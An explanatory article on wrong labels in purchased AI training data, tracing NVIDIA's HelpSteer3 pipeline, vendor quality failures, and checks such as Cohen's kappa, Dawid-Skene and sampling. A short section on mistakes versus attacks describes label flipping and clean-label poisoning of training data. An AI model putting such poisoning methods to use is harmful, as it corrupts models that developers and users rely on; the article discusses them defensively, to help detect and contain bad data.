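# Mislabelled training data from vendors, and the use of dataset lineage and trust levels to contain it

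## Labels, data vendors and unintentional poisoning

Many machine-learning datasets pair each training example with a label, which is the answer the dataset's makers want a model to learn for that example. The label might be the word "truck" for a photograph of a truck, or a good reply to a customer's question. Annotators, usually people but sometimes other models, assign the labels. A label error is a label that is wrong by the standard the makers set for the dataset.

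AI developers buy much of this work from data vendors, outside companies that supply examples, labels or both. Mercor, a vendor that pays lawyers, doctors, writers and other professionals to produce and grade training examples, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose AI models, according to figures from The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

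Enough wrong labels of the same kind can change a model's behaviour, even if everyone involved meant well. Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for training data corruption that has this effect, and they nearly always mean corruption by an attacker. In unintentional poisoning, the corruption is accidental.

### Four forms of label

The simplest label is a category from a fixed list. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 experts on training data for driver-assistance and self-driving systems. One expert gave the standard example of a list with cars, trucks and vans, where different people put the same vehicle in different categories. Labelling a van as a truck is a label error.

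Language models also learn from written answers. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a Mercor contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot and an ideal answer to each. Such an answer can read well and still be wrong. One of the annotator instructions reproduced in full in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) concerns how often Spain has won the European football championship. "Three times (1964, 2008, 2012)" was correct until Spain won again in July 2024. An annotator who gave it as the ideal answer a month later would have produced a wrong label.

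The same football question can also be mislabelled when the label is a score. Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA had annotators rate the correctness of replies from 1 to 5, and told them to mark down the outdated answer unless the reply stated how old its information was. A score of 5 for "three times" without that caveat is therefore an error. The label may also be a preference between two replies to one prompt. NVIDIA's scale runs from −3, which means that the first reply is much better, to +3, which means that the second is. If the first reply gives three titles, the second gives four, and they are otherwise alike, then −2 is wrong because it favours the outdated answer.

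Katya's project also produced long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors writing such lists, known as rubrics, to teach models and evaluate their responses. Because rubrics are used to generate scores, one bad criterion can distort every score that depends on it.

### One batch, from guidelines to training

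NVIDIA published its instructions and processing steps for HelpSteer3-Preference, so readers can trace the dataset's 40,476 comparisons through most of their production.

Annotators worked from written guidelines that list the tasks they must skip, such as requests for medical advice, define the points on each scale, and ask for a sentence or two of justification with every preference. They could check facts with a search engine but not a chatbot. The prompts came from real users in two public collections, ShareGPT and WildChat, and each had replies from two different models out of a pool of 17.

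Two vendors then recruited and managed the annotators. Scale AI handled the general, scientific and coding prompts, and Translated handled the prompts in 13 languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair of replies independently.

Labelling instructions can change before they reach annotators, and a published protocol does not show this. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that carmakers' requirements often reach annotators incomplete or altered, after passing through other companies. Another, at an annotation firm, said that the firm frequently rewrites its clients' guidelines, and that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand them. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Some developers do stay in close touch with their vendors. *SAM 3* (2025), on a model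 that outlines objects in images, describes weekly meetings with the vendor and guidelines that the researchers amended as new corner cases turned up. The amendments cut repeat errors, but they also mean that a project's early and late labels may follow different rules. That is a good reason to number the versions of the guidelines. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes this, along with compulsory retraining of annotators after any major change.

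NVIDIA then filtered the labels, dropping any pair for which at least one annotator had chosen "neither response is valid". For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgments closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise used their average, rounded to a whole number, as the label. For example, if five annotators enter −3, −2, −2, +1 and +2, the filter keeps the three negative numbers and the label becomes −2. This works well if the two dissenters were careless, but if they looked the matter up while the other three remembered only Spain's older titles, the filter discards the judgments of the two who checked.

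Agreement between annotators in the finished dataset is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements are penalised more than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of that, along with strict recruitment and quality control. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because annotators can make the same mistake.

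The two vendors' labels are also distributed differently. Scale AI's cluster around −2 and +2, while Translated's cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or otherwise, to give firmer verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT users' older, simpler requests, so the two replies differed less. This second explanation doesn't fit the coding prompts well, since they also came from ShareGPT but show the two peaks, perhaps because code is harder. Neither rating style makes any single label wrong, but a model trained on both vendors' labels will learn a difference in style that happens to coincide with language.

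*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that, after delivery, NVIDIA combined data from HelpSteer3, the collection this batch belongs to, with part of a public set of human preferences and some synthetic safety data. NVIDIA used the mixture to train a reward model, which learns to judge replies as the annotators did. Its judgments then supply the reward signal, the score that determines which outputs another model is trained to produce more often. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture for another model. A wrong preference in the original batch is by then several steps removed from anything a user sees, and nobody could trace it to its vendor by reading the model's replies.

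Merging datasets also causes problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a pool of 2.8 million general-purpose examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Some of the sources contained inaccurate answers, and their labelling conventions conflicted. The developers therefore had two DeepSeek models write new answers. Where a question had a reference answer, they discarded any new answer that didn't match it. If a reference answer is wrong, this filter will discard correct answers and keep those that repeat the error.

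### Random and systematic errors

A tired annotator who occasionally clicks "truck" instead of "van" makes random errors. Whether she makes a mistake, and which wrong label she picks, does not depend on what is in the picture. A systematic error recurs in the same direction for the same kind of example. Saeeda and colleagues heard about data in which red cars were repeatedly mislabelled, possibly because supervisors had interpreted the rules differently. They also heard about a list of categories, drawn up in the United States, that had no entry for trams, so even a careful annotator could not label a tram correctly.

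*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency issued with partner agencies, says that random error "balances out on the average" and statistical bias does not. Random errors balance out only if there are enough correct examples of the same kind. In a small slice of the data (a subset that shares a feature, such as one language, product or hospital), a few random errors may make up most of what the model has to learn from.

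There is some reason to expect systematic errors from vendors in particular, even when their annotators are careful. Everyone on a project reads the same guidelines, takes the same training and answers to the same reviewers, so a false rule reaches all of them at once, and the most diligent annotators apply it most faithfully. Software that suggests labels in advance can have the same effect. One interviewee had seen annotators trust such a tool so much that they simply approved its output. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how often any of this happens. Still, when Saeeda and colleagues showed their list of error types to four practitioners, the practitioners rated systematic mislabelling among the most damaging.

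Disagreement between annotators does not alone prove an error. One expert recalled uncertainty about whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. If the guidelines do not settle the point, two annotators can give opposite labels without violating them, and the fault lies in the guidelines.

### Mistakes and attacks

The NSA warns that third-party data may be inaccurate "either unintentionally or through malicious intent", and uses the word "poisoned" only for the malicious kind, but the two can look the same in the data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines label flipping, the simplest attack on labels, as altering chosen labels while leaving the examples unchanged. With two categories, 0 and 1, the attacker changes a label *y* to 1 − *y*. An annotator who misreads the guidelines and swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 makes the same change. The two resulting files can be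 identical, and a model will then learn the same thing from either.

Several defences work against both accidental and deliberate mislabelling because they do not depend on knowing why the labels are wrong. A developer can have a second person relabel a sample, compare a vendor's labels with those of trusted experts, as *MENLO* (2025) did in a study of language quality, or record who supplied which rows.

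An attacker, however, can pick the labels whose reversal does the most harm, or avoid wrong labels altogether. In what *SAGE* (2026) calls a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to the examples and leaves the labels correct, so an inspection that would quickly expose a flipped label does not detect the attack. Nobody designs mistakes to escape notice, and they do not adapt when the checks change. The people who made them often have no reason to hide them, although a vendor with a contract at stake may be slow to admit them. But some security measures are useless against mistakes. A digital signature, for example, can show that a file has not changed since the vendor signed it, but not whether its labels were correct in the first place.

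Some conduct falls between an honest mistake and an attack. While collecting preferences for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the researchers removed more than 350 annotators who had repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. Their removal rules also covered "active adversarial behavior", which included pasting in the same feedback and apparently using AI tools to write it. People who do this probably want to finish faster and get paid, not to harm the model. But they want their work to pass inspection, and in that respect they are more like attackers than like annotators who misunderstood a rule.

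### Benchmark contamination

Training data is usually called "contaminated", as distinct from poisoned, when questions from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, have leaked into it. The leaked answers may be correct, but a model that has seen them will score higher on the benchmark than its ability warrants.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, has both label errors and contamination. Automated tests grade the models' work and act as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or task descriptions were seriously flawed, which amounts to label error. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. OpenAI audited only tasks its model struggled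 with, so the percentage can't be extended to the other 362, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks are already a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found contamination when it got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recite details of the original fixes for certain tasks, in some cases the exact code.

A flawed answer key lowers scores by failing correct work, while leaked answers raise them by letting a model pass without doing the work. Both faults can affect the same task, as when tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning, recalled from the software's release history that such a parameter existed. OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also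 broken.

Leaked test questions and wrong labels need different remedies. For mathematics, coding and science, *Nemotron-Cascade* removed training examples that shared a nine-word sequence with a test question. This kind of filter catches leaks reasonably well but does not detect wrong labels.

### Records of where data came from and where it went

If NVIDIA discovered that the labels for one language in the HelpSteer3 batch were wrong, it could easily correct the file. But it would need records to find out how the error arose and which later datasets and models had used the wrong labels.

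Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and how. RAND's *Data Provenance*, borrowing from IBM, describes it as a historical record of the data's origins and processing. For the faulty labels, it would include the vendor's name, the version of the guidelines and the filtering rules. Lineage is the chain from source data to the datasets derived from it and the models trained on them. Here it would run from HelpSteer3 to the mixture for Nemotron 3 Nano, the reward model and then Nemotron-Cascade 2.

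A dataset catalogue is a searchable register with one record for each version of each dataset that an organisation holds. The record can include the version's provenance, its lineage and its validation status, which lists the checks it has passed, failed or not yet had.

A trust level is a grade on a dataset version that determines what the organisation may use it for, such as small experiments only or any training run. Assigning this grade is called trust tagging. A version can pass every validation check and still deserve a low trust level, for example if the checks covered file formats but not labels, or if the same vendor's last delivery was bad.

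Quarantining a dataset version bars it from new training runs while someone investigates it. Quarantine does not affect models already trained on that version, and the organisation needs the dataset's lineage to find those models.

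## Reported quality failures at data-labelling companies

Data vendors rarely publish their error rates, and AI developers seldom say which vendors they use. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites a business database listing almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, and notes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used. Most public knowledge of bad batches therefore comes from journalists, who depend on leaked files and anonymous sources.

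### Scale AI

Scale AI, one of the two vendors behind NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 batch, has had the most coverage. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion. Within months, TechCrunch reported in "Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI" that researchers in Meta's new AI laboratory considered Scale AI's data low-quality and preferred its competitors Surge AI and Mercor. TechCrunch did not name its sources, and a Meta spokesperson disputed that there was a quality problem. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a polemical blog post on casilli.fr, repeats the story as fact and says that Meta was defrauded, but adds no information about the labels.

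"Poor" could mean that the answers were wrong, or that they were correct but the questions were ones a strong model could already handle. OpenAI was leaving Scale AI at about the same time, for reasons closer to the second. According to ForkLog's *OpenAI Ends Partnership with Scale AI Following Meta Deal*, which relays Bloomberg, an OpenAI representative said that the company had begun to cut back before the deal and wanted suppliers for more complex models. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) suggests instead that OpenAI was reacting to the deal. OpenAI's stated reasons are little evidence of how often Scale AI's labels were wrong.

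The most specific allegations come from the business magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises them. Scale AI was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded it with what the documents call spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some of those Scale AI caught came back by disguising their location.

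Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before the data reached customers. Both accounts could be true, since the former contractors described what people submitted and Scale AI described what it delivered. Google's copy of the data would show how much spam got through, but it isn't public.

Business Insider found 85 of Scale AI's working documents open to anyone with the link, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document Practices*. Some of them marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Leaving these grades public was careless, but keeping them was sensible. If a vendor also records who labelled each row of a dataset, then when it catches someone cheating in April, it can find and recheck everything they did in March. A buyer can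 do something similar with whole vendors by giving each one a trust level.

Companies that label data in-house still risk careless labels. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Meta was drafting its own engineers to label data, and that they were openly angry about it.

### Surge AI and Mercor

In July 2025 Business Insider found a Surge AI spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. It listed websites that annotators could and could not use while writing prompts and answers for Anthropic's model Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the list permitted more than 120 sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and barred more than 50, including the New York Times, Reddit, Stanford and the academic publisher Wiley. Anthropic said that it had not known of the list and that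 Surge AI had made it without Anthropic's involvement. Surge AI declined to comment on that point, according to the Business Insider text reproduced in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI models*.

Nobody has shown that the list caused any wrong labels, and copyright was probably the reason for the bans. But if Anthropic's statement is accurate, a vendor was setting a rule for a whole project without telling the developer, and such a rule can cause systematic errors. Annotators writing medical answers, for example, are allowed to consult the New England Journal of Medicine but not Wiley's journals. If a correction has appeared only in a Wiley journal, every annotator will miss it, and Anthropic's provenance records would not explain why.

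Annotators' use of chatbots came up again in September 2026, this time at Mercor. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, two of them through Mercor. One had been fired for using AI and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that companies fired people for this all the time. Mercor replied that its contracts forbid the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

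A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose between replies at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst. Choosing at random adds random errors to the labels, and deliberately picking the worst reply is a small label-flipping attack.

None of these reports measures the effect of bad labels on a model. Landymore speculates that spam from Scale AI might help explain the mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, but offers no evidence. Testing this would require an ablation, in which Google trains otherwise identical models with and without the suspect data and compares them. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese feature on the data trade, describes buyers who now run ablations on each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. It also describes batches that one developer praises after training and another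 rejects. The effect of a batch therefore depends partly on the model and the rest of its training data, so one developer's private ablation may be of little use to another. An ablation that measures only the average gain can also miss harm in a small slice.

### How the errors arise

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, provides the broadest evidence about working conditions. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

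The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists supporting workers' organisations as one of its purposes. The percentages can't be generalised to all data workers, and the organisers did not check anyone's labels. The survey does, however, contain detailed descriptions of how a conscientious person can end up submitting a wrong answer.

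Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours, with no pay for extra time. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, a worker who watched the whole video would earn about $1.17. A cap like this turns an hourly wage into pay per task, and it causes a systematic error because hurried annotators miss violations near the end of long videos.

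Training is often inadequate. About 36% of respondents called theirs ineffective. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87% "regularly" get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this includes people who get them only about once a month. 46% get them several times a week or more. Lack of expertise does the most damage in specialist subjects. Google used to encourage raters to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who understands the prose of a medical answer but not the dosage will then score the answer on its prose.

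Ambiguous or changing guidelines make this worse. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. That is one person's guess, but it fits what Saeeda and colleagues heard from annotation firms about garbled requirements. Review can introduce errors too. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier, a Scale AI platform, said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their answers. Managers preferred workers to produce more rather than appeal carefully.

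Time pressure and low pay also give annotators a reason to paste in AI output. One contractor who did so told Cox they had "needed a little boost". Annotators who misremember a fact will often get it wrong in different ways, but if they all ask the same chatbot, they may well submit the same wrong answer. The researcher Jinyan Su, cited by Z Finance, writes that many small data start-ups themselves sell almost nothing but synthetic data, with at most a quick check by a person.

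There is also no dependable way to catch AI text. Scale AI advised supervisors on the Google programme to use the detector ZeroGPT. One of the documents Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use detectors, because they are unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. They will catch lazy copying this way, but will probably miss AI text that a contractor has edited.

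Subcontracting adds to most of these pressures. GlobalLogic, which rates AI output for Google, hires some of its workers through at least seven other firms. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* quotes the sociologist Antonio Casilli on a chain in which a US company uses a Chinese platform, which uses a Japanese one. Z Finance, crediting the Chinese outlet 硅星人, follows one order down such a chain. An unnamed Beijing developer ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, and a regional firm then passed it to campus agents and organisers of part-time work at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who did the work got between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item, 3% to 6% of what the developer had paid.

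Each time work is subcontracted, the record of who did it can disappear. *数采商眼里的具身智能* (黄, 2026) reports that some robot-training recordings now sell for a few yuan an hour and have passed through so many subcontractors that nobody can say where they came from or how often they have been sold. A buyer who finds a systematic error in such a recording has nobody to ask about the cause.

### Hidden questions with known answers

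The usual quality checks are fairly good at finding careless or dishonest annotators but much worse at finding mistakes that annotators share. The simplest check is to mix questions with known answers into an annotator's ordinary work. If the annotator gets *k* out of *n* right, *k*/*n* estimates their accuracy.

Some people can pass a short test by guessing. Someone who chooses at random between two options has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 questions right. If all 800 spammers in the Scale AI story had guessed on such a test, about 44 would have passed. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, about 5 would have. A spammer who asks a chatbot may do much better than one who guesses.

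Known-answer questions also depend on a correct answer key. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that management expected 97% accuracy, although there was almost no training and the instructions did not cover the range of AI replies to be rated. If the people who wrote those instructions also wrote the key, a score of 97% shows only that an annotator follows the instructions, and annotators lose marks for answering correctly where the instructions are wrong.

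### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

A second check needs no answer key. Two annotators label the same examples, and the vendor measures how often they agree. Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is very common, so Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each annotator gave each answer at their usual rate without looking at the examples. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of 100 replies "acceptable" and 10 "unacceptable", and agree on 84 of them. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance.

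Low kappa is a good warning that something is wrong with the annotators, the guidelines or the question, but high kappa is much less informative. Suppose a vendor is labelling 1,000 photographs of 500 cars, 400 trucks and 100 vans. The developer wants three categories, but the vendor's guidelines tell annotators to label vans as trucks. Two careful annotators will agree on every photograph, so observed agreement and kappa will both be 1, yet all 100 vans, 10% of the photographs, will be mislabelled. If one annotator carelessly labels a few vans correctly, kappa will fall even though that annotator's labels are more accurate.

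Similarly, two annotators who paste output from the same chatbot will tend to agree, and a vendor that rewards agreement will rate them highly.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Kappa summarises the agreement between two annotators in one number. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that jointly estimates the correct labels and each annotator's pattern of errors. It needs several annotators per example, but no answer key.

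For each annotator *j*, the method fills in a table of probabilities θⱼ(*k*, *l*), the chance that *j* answers *l* when the correct label is *k*. It starts by taking the majority answer as the provisional label for each example. It then counts how often each annotator gave each answer for each provisional label, which fills in the tables, and works out how common each category is, π(*k*). Next it uses the tables to recalculate the probability of every possible label for every example:

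P(*k* | answers) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *l*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *l*₂) × …

With these probabilities it fills in the tables again, and it repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This method can choose a label that most annotators did not give. Suppose vans and trucks are equally common, and annotator A labels both correctly 95% of the time. B and C label about 95% of trucks correctly but call 60% of vans trucks. For one photograph, A answers "van" while B and C answer "truck". The weight for "van" is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.342, and for "truck" it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045. The probability that the vehicle is a van is 0.342 / 0.387, or about 88%, so the method chooses "van".

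The multiplication is valid only if annotators make mistakes independently, given the correct label. Shared guidelines break this assumption. If four annotators of the 1,000 photographs learn the false rule about vans and a fifth learns the right one, the majority labels all 100 vans as trucks. The method then estimates that there are 500 trucks and that the fifth annotator mislabels 20% of them. The true explanation, that the other four mislabel 100 vans, fits the answers equally well, so further rounds of calculation will not find it. A vendor that used these tables to decide whom to dismiss would dismiss the only annotator who labelled the vans correctly.

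Many datasets have only one label per example, so neither kappa nor Dawid-Skene can be used on them. Confident learning can still find labels that may be wrong by comparing them with a trained model's predictions.

### Inspecting a sample

The buyer can also have a trusted expert relabel part of a delivery. How the buyer chooses that part matters more than its size. According to Z Finance, buyers usually inspect 3% to 5% of a delivery, so contractors label the first 5% carefully and fill the rest with scripts. This works only on a buyer who checks from the front, who could read the first 5,000 rows of a 100,000-row delivery and find nothing wrong. If the buyer drew just five rows at random, the chance that all five came from the carefully labelled part would be about 1 in 3.2 million.

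Suppose an expert checks 300 random labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. The buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but a dataset of 100,000 rows could still contain almost 1,000 wrong labels. For a clean sample of *n* labels, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/*n*.

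The calculation doesn't show where those errors are, and they may all be in one place. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 rows concern one product, and all 500 are wrong. The overall error rate is only 0.5%. A random sample of 300 rows has about a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of containing none of the product's rows and about a 34% chance of containing exactly one, which looks like an isolated mistake. So more than half the time, the buyer either finds no errors or has little reason to look further, and a model trained on the delivery gets only wrong labels for that product.

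Sampling each slice separately works much better. One correctly judged row about the product would reveal an error, and if 29 sampled rows were all clean, the buyer could be 95% confident that the slice's error rate is below about 10%, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The expert must judge rows by the developer's own standard, because an expert who uses the vendor's guidelines will approve every mislabelled van. Language and product are usually visible in the data, but a buyer can sample by annotator, subcontractor or guideline version only if the vendor recorded them for each row.

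## Experiments with random and systematic label errors in classifiers

A classifier is a model that assigns each example to one of a fixed list of categories. The harm from wrong labels depends on both how many there are and which examples have them.

Suppose a company wants to sort customer-support tickets into billing, technical and spam. It buys labels for 100,000 past tickets from five vendors, which label 20,000 each. Of the 100,000 tickets, 3,000 are in Spanish, and all of those are genuine requests. Four vendors make no mistakes. The fifth labels every Spanish ticket it receives as spam, perhaps because someone told its annotators to reject anything they couldn't read.

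If the company sends all the Spanish tickets to the fifth vendor, 3% of the labels are wrong and the model learns to classify Spanish tickets as spam. If it assigns tickets to vendors at random, the fifth vendor gets about 600 of the Spanish ones. The other 2,400 have correct labels, so the model should still learn to sort Spanish tickets properly. The overall error rate also falls to 0.6%, but the distribution of the errors matters more. If 3,000 errors were scattered evenly over all 100,000 tickets, only about 90 would fall on Spanish ones, and they would do very little harm.

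### The noise transition matrix

Researchers call label errors "label noise" and describe them with a noise transition matrix. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gives the usual definition:

*T*ᵢⱼ = P(the label is *j* | the true class is *i*)

Each row belongs to one true class and adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the chances of a correct label. If the fifth vendor labels a share *s* of the Spanish tickets, the matrix for Spanish tickets is:

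| True class | Labelled billing | Labelled technical | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1 − *s* | 0 | *s* |
| Technical | 0 | 1 − *s* | *s* |
| Spam | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Now let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a ticket with certain contents truly belongs to class *i*. The probability that its label is *j* is the sum over all the true classes it might have:

*q*ⱼ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *T*ᵢⱼ

Most classifiers output a probability *r*ⱼ for each class *j*, and training penalises them by −log *r*ⱼ when the label is *j*. If a fraction *q*ⱼ of such tickets are labelled *j*, their average penalty is −Σⱼ *q*ⱼ log *r*ⱼ. This exceeds its minimum by Σⱼ *q*ⱼ log(*q*ⱼ / *r*ⱼ), which is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model therefore reproduces the distribution of the labels, including the errors.

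If a ticket's true class is certain, *q* is that class's row of the matrix. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves that the model's most probable answer is then correct for every class exactly when *T*ᵢᵢ > *T*ᵢⱼ for every wrong label *j*. This condition, called diagonal dominance, can hold even when most labels are wrong. *LiLAW* (2025) points out that the correct label can still be the most common one when the mistakes are spread over many wrong classes. With ten classes, for example, the correct label could appear 28% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels 8% of the time.

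The fifth vendor's mistakes all go to one wrong class, so the classifier learns the correct label only if most of the affected tickets are labelled correctly. At *s* = 0.2, a Spanish billing ticket has an 80% chance of being labelled "billing" and a 20% chance of being labelled "spam", so the classifier predicts "billing". At *s* = 1, every such ticket is labelled "spam", and the classifier predicts that instead. The prediction changes when *s* passes one half, which takes just over 1,500 wrong labels, or 1.5% of the dataset. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to an attacker, who can reverse what a model learns about a region of the data by flipping slightly more than half of the labels there.

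The threshold is lower for ambiguous tickets. Suppose a customer writes only that their account doesn't work, and 55% of such tickets are technical and 45% are billing. If the fifth vendor labels 40% of the Spanish ones, the labels come out as 33% technical, 27% billing and 40% spam. Spam is then the most common label, although most of the labels are correct. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that errors are safe for all examples, however ambiguous, if and only if they are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the correct label remains more likely than any wrong one.

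Label errors also change the model's scores even when the correct class still scores highest. At *s* = 0.2, a model that reproduces the label distribution gives every Spanish ticket a 20% probability of being spam. If the company hides tickets with a spam probability above 15%, it will hide all the Spanish ones.

### Errors that an average conceals

A single matrix for the whole dataset would not reveal the problem. Suppose 3% of billing tickets are in Spanish and the fifth vendor labels them all "spam". Billing tickets overall then have a 97% chance of a correct label and a 3% chance of "spam", so the matrix easily passes the test for diagonal dominance even though every Spanish billing ticket is mislabelled.

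For this reason, researchers distinguish errors by what they depend on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sets out three standard categories. Errors "completely at random" depend on neither the example's class nor its content. Errors "at random" depend only on its class and, despite the name, can be quite systematic. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at about the same rate whatever the photograph looks like. Errors "not at random" depend on the content too, as when annotators mislabel blurry X-rays more often than clear ones. The fifth vendor's errors are of this kind because they depend on the ticket's language. To describe such errors, Zhu and colleagues let the matrix vary with the content *x* and write it as *E*(*x*).

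A vendor's overall accuracy has the same weakness as an overall matrix. If tickets are assigned randomly, the fifth vendor mislabels 600 of its 20,000 tickets and is 97% accurate. If its 20,000 include all the Spanish tickets, it mislabels 3,000 and is 85% accurate. Its annotators follow the same rule in both cases, and a buyer who saw only the 97% would have no reason to keep Spanish tickets away from them.

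### Networks that memorise random labels

The derivation above assumes that a model reproduces the overall mix of labels for similar examples, but large neural networks can also memorise each example's label. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by training ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one.

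One network, a small version of Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images but only 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on new images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, and still fitted about 90% with common techniques for discouraging memorisation.

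High training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct. The finding is a decade old, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from it in examining why networks that can memorise anything learn general patterns from correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every training label, and their errors on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions. So a network trained on the randomly shared tickets might classify most new Spanish tickets correctly but classify some as spam because each resembles one of the 600 mislabelled tickets.

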